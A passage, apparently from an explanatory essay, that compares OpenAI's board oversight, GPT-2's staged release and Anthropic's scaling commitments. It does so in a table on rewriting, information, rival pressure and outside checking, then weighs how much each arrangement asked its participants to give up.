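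| Could the people it bound rewrite it alone? | Not legally, but staff forced most of the directors out by threatening to leave | Yes. OpenAI set the schedule | Yes. Executives proposed changes and Anthropic's own board approved them |
| Did the people in charge get the information they needed? | No. They relied mostly on the executives they supervised | Partly. OpenAI had outside studies but couldn't see what skilled attackers were doing | Partly. Tests often couldn't show whether a model was dangerous |
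| Did it survive a rival's next move? | No. Microsoft offered the staff jobs | Yes. OpenAI kept to gradual release after others had built similar models | No. Anthropic added an exception for careless rivals, then dropped the promise |
| Could outsiders check? | Hardly. OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation | Mostly. Anyone could test the smaller versions, and selected partners the larger ones | Partly. The policy was public, but Anthropic judged its own test results |

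GPT-2's staged release comes out best, but it faced the easiest test. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it lost no customers by waiting. OpenAI's board was trying to remove a popular chief executive just before a sale of employees' shares. Anthropic's commitment could have required the company to stop training while its competitors continued. Adding up the answers would therefore be misleading without accounting for how much each arrangement required people to give up.
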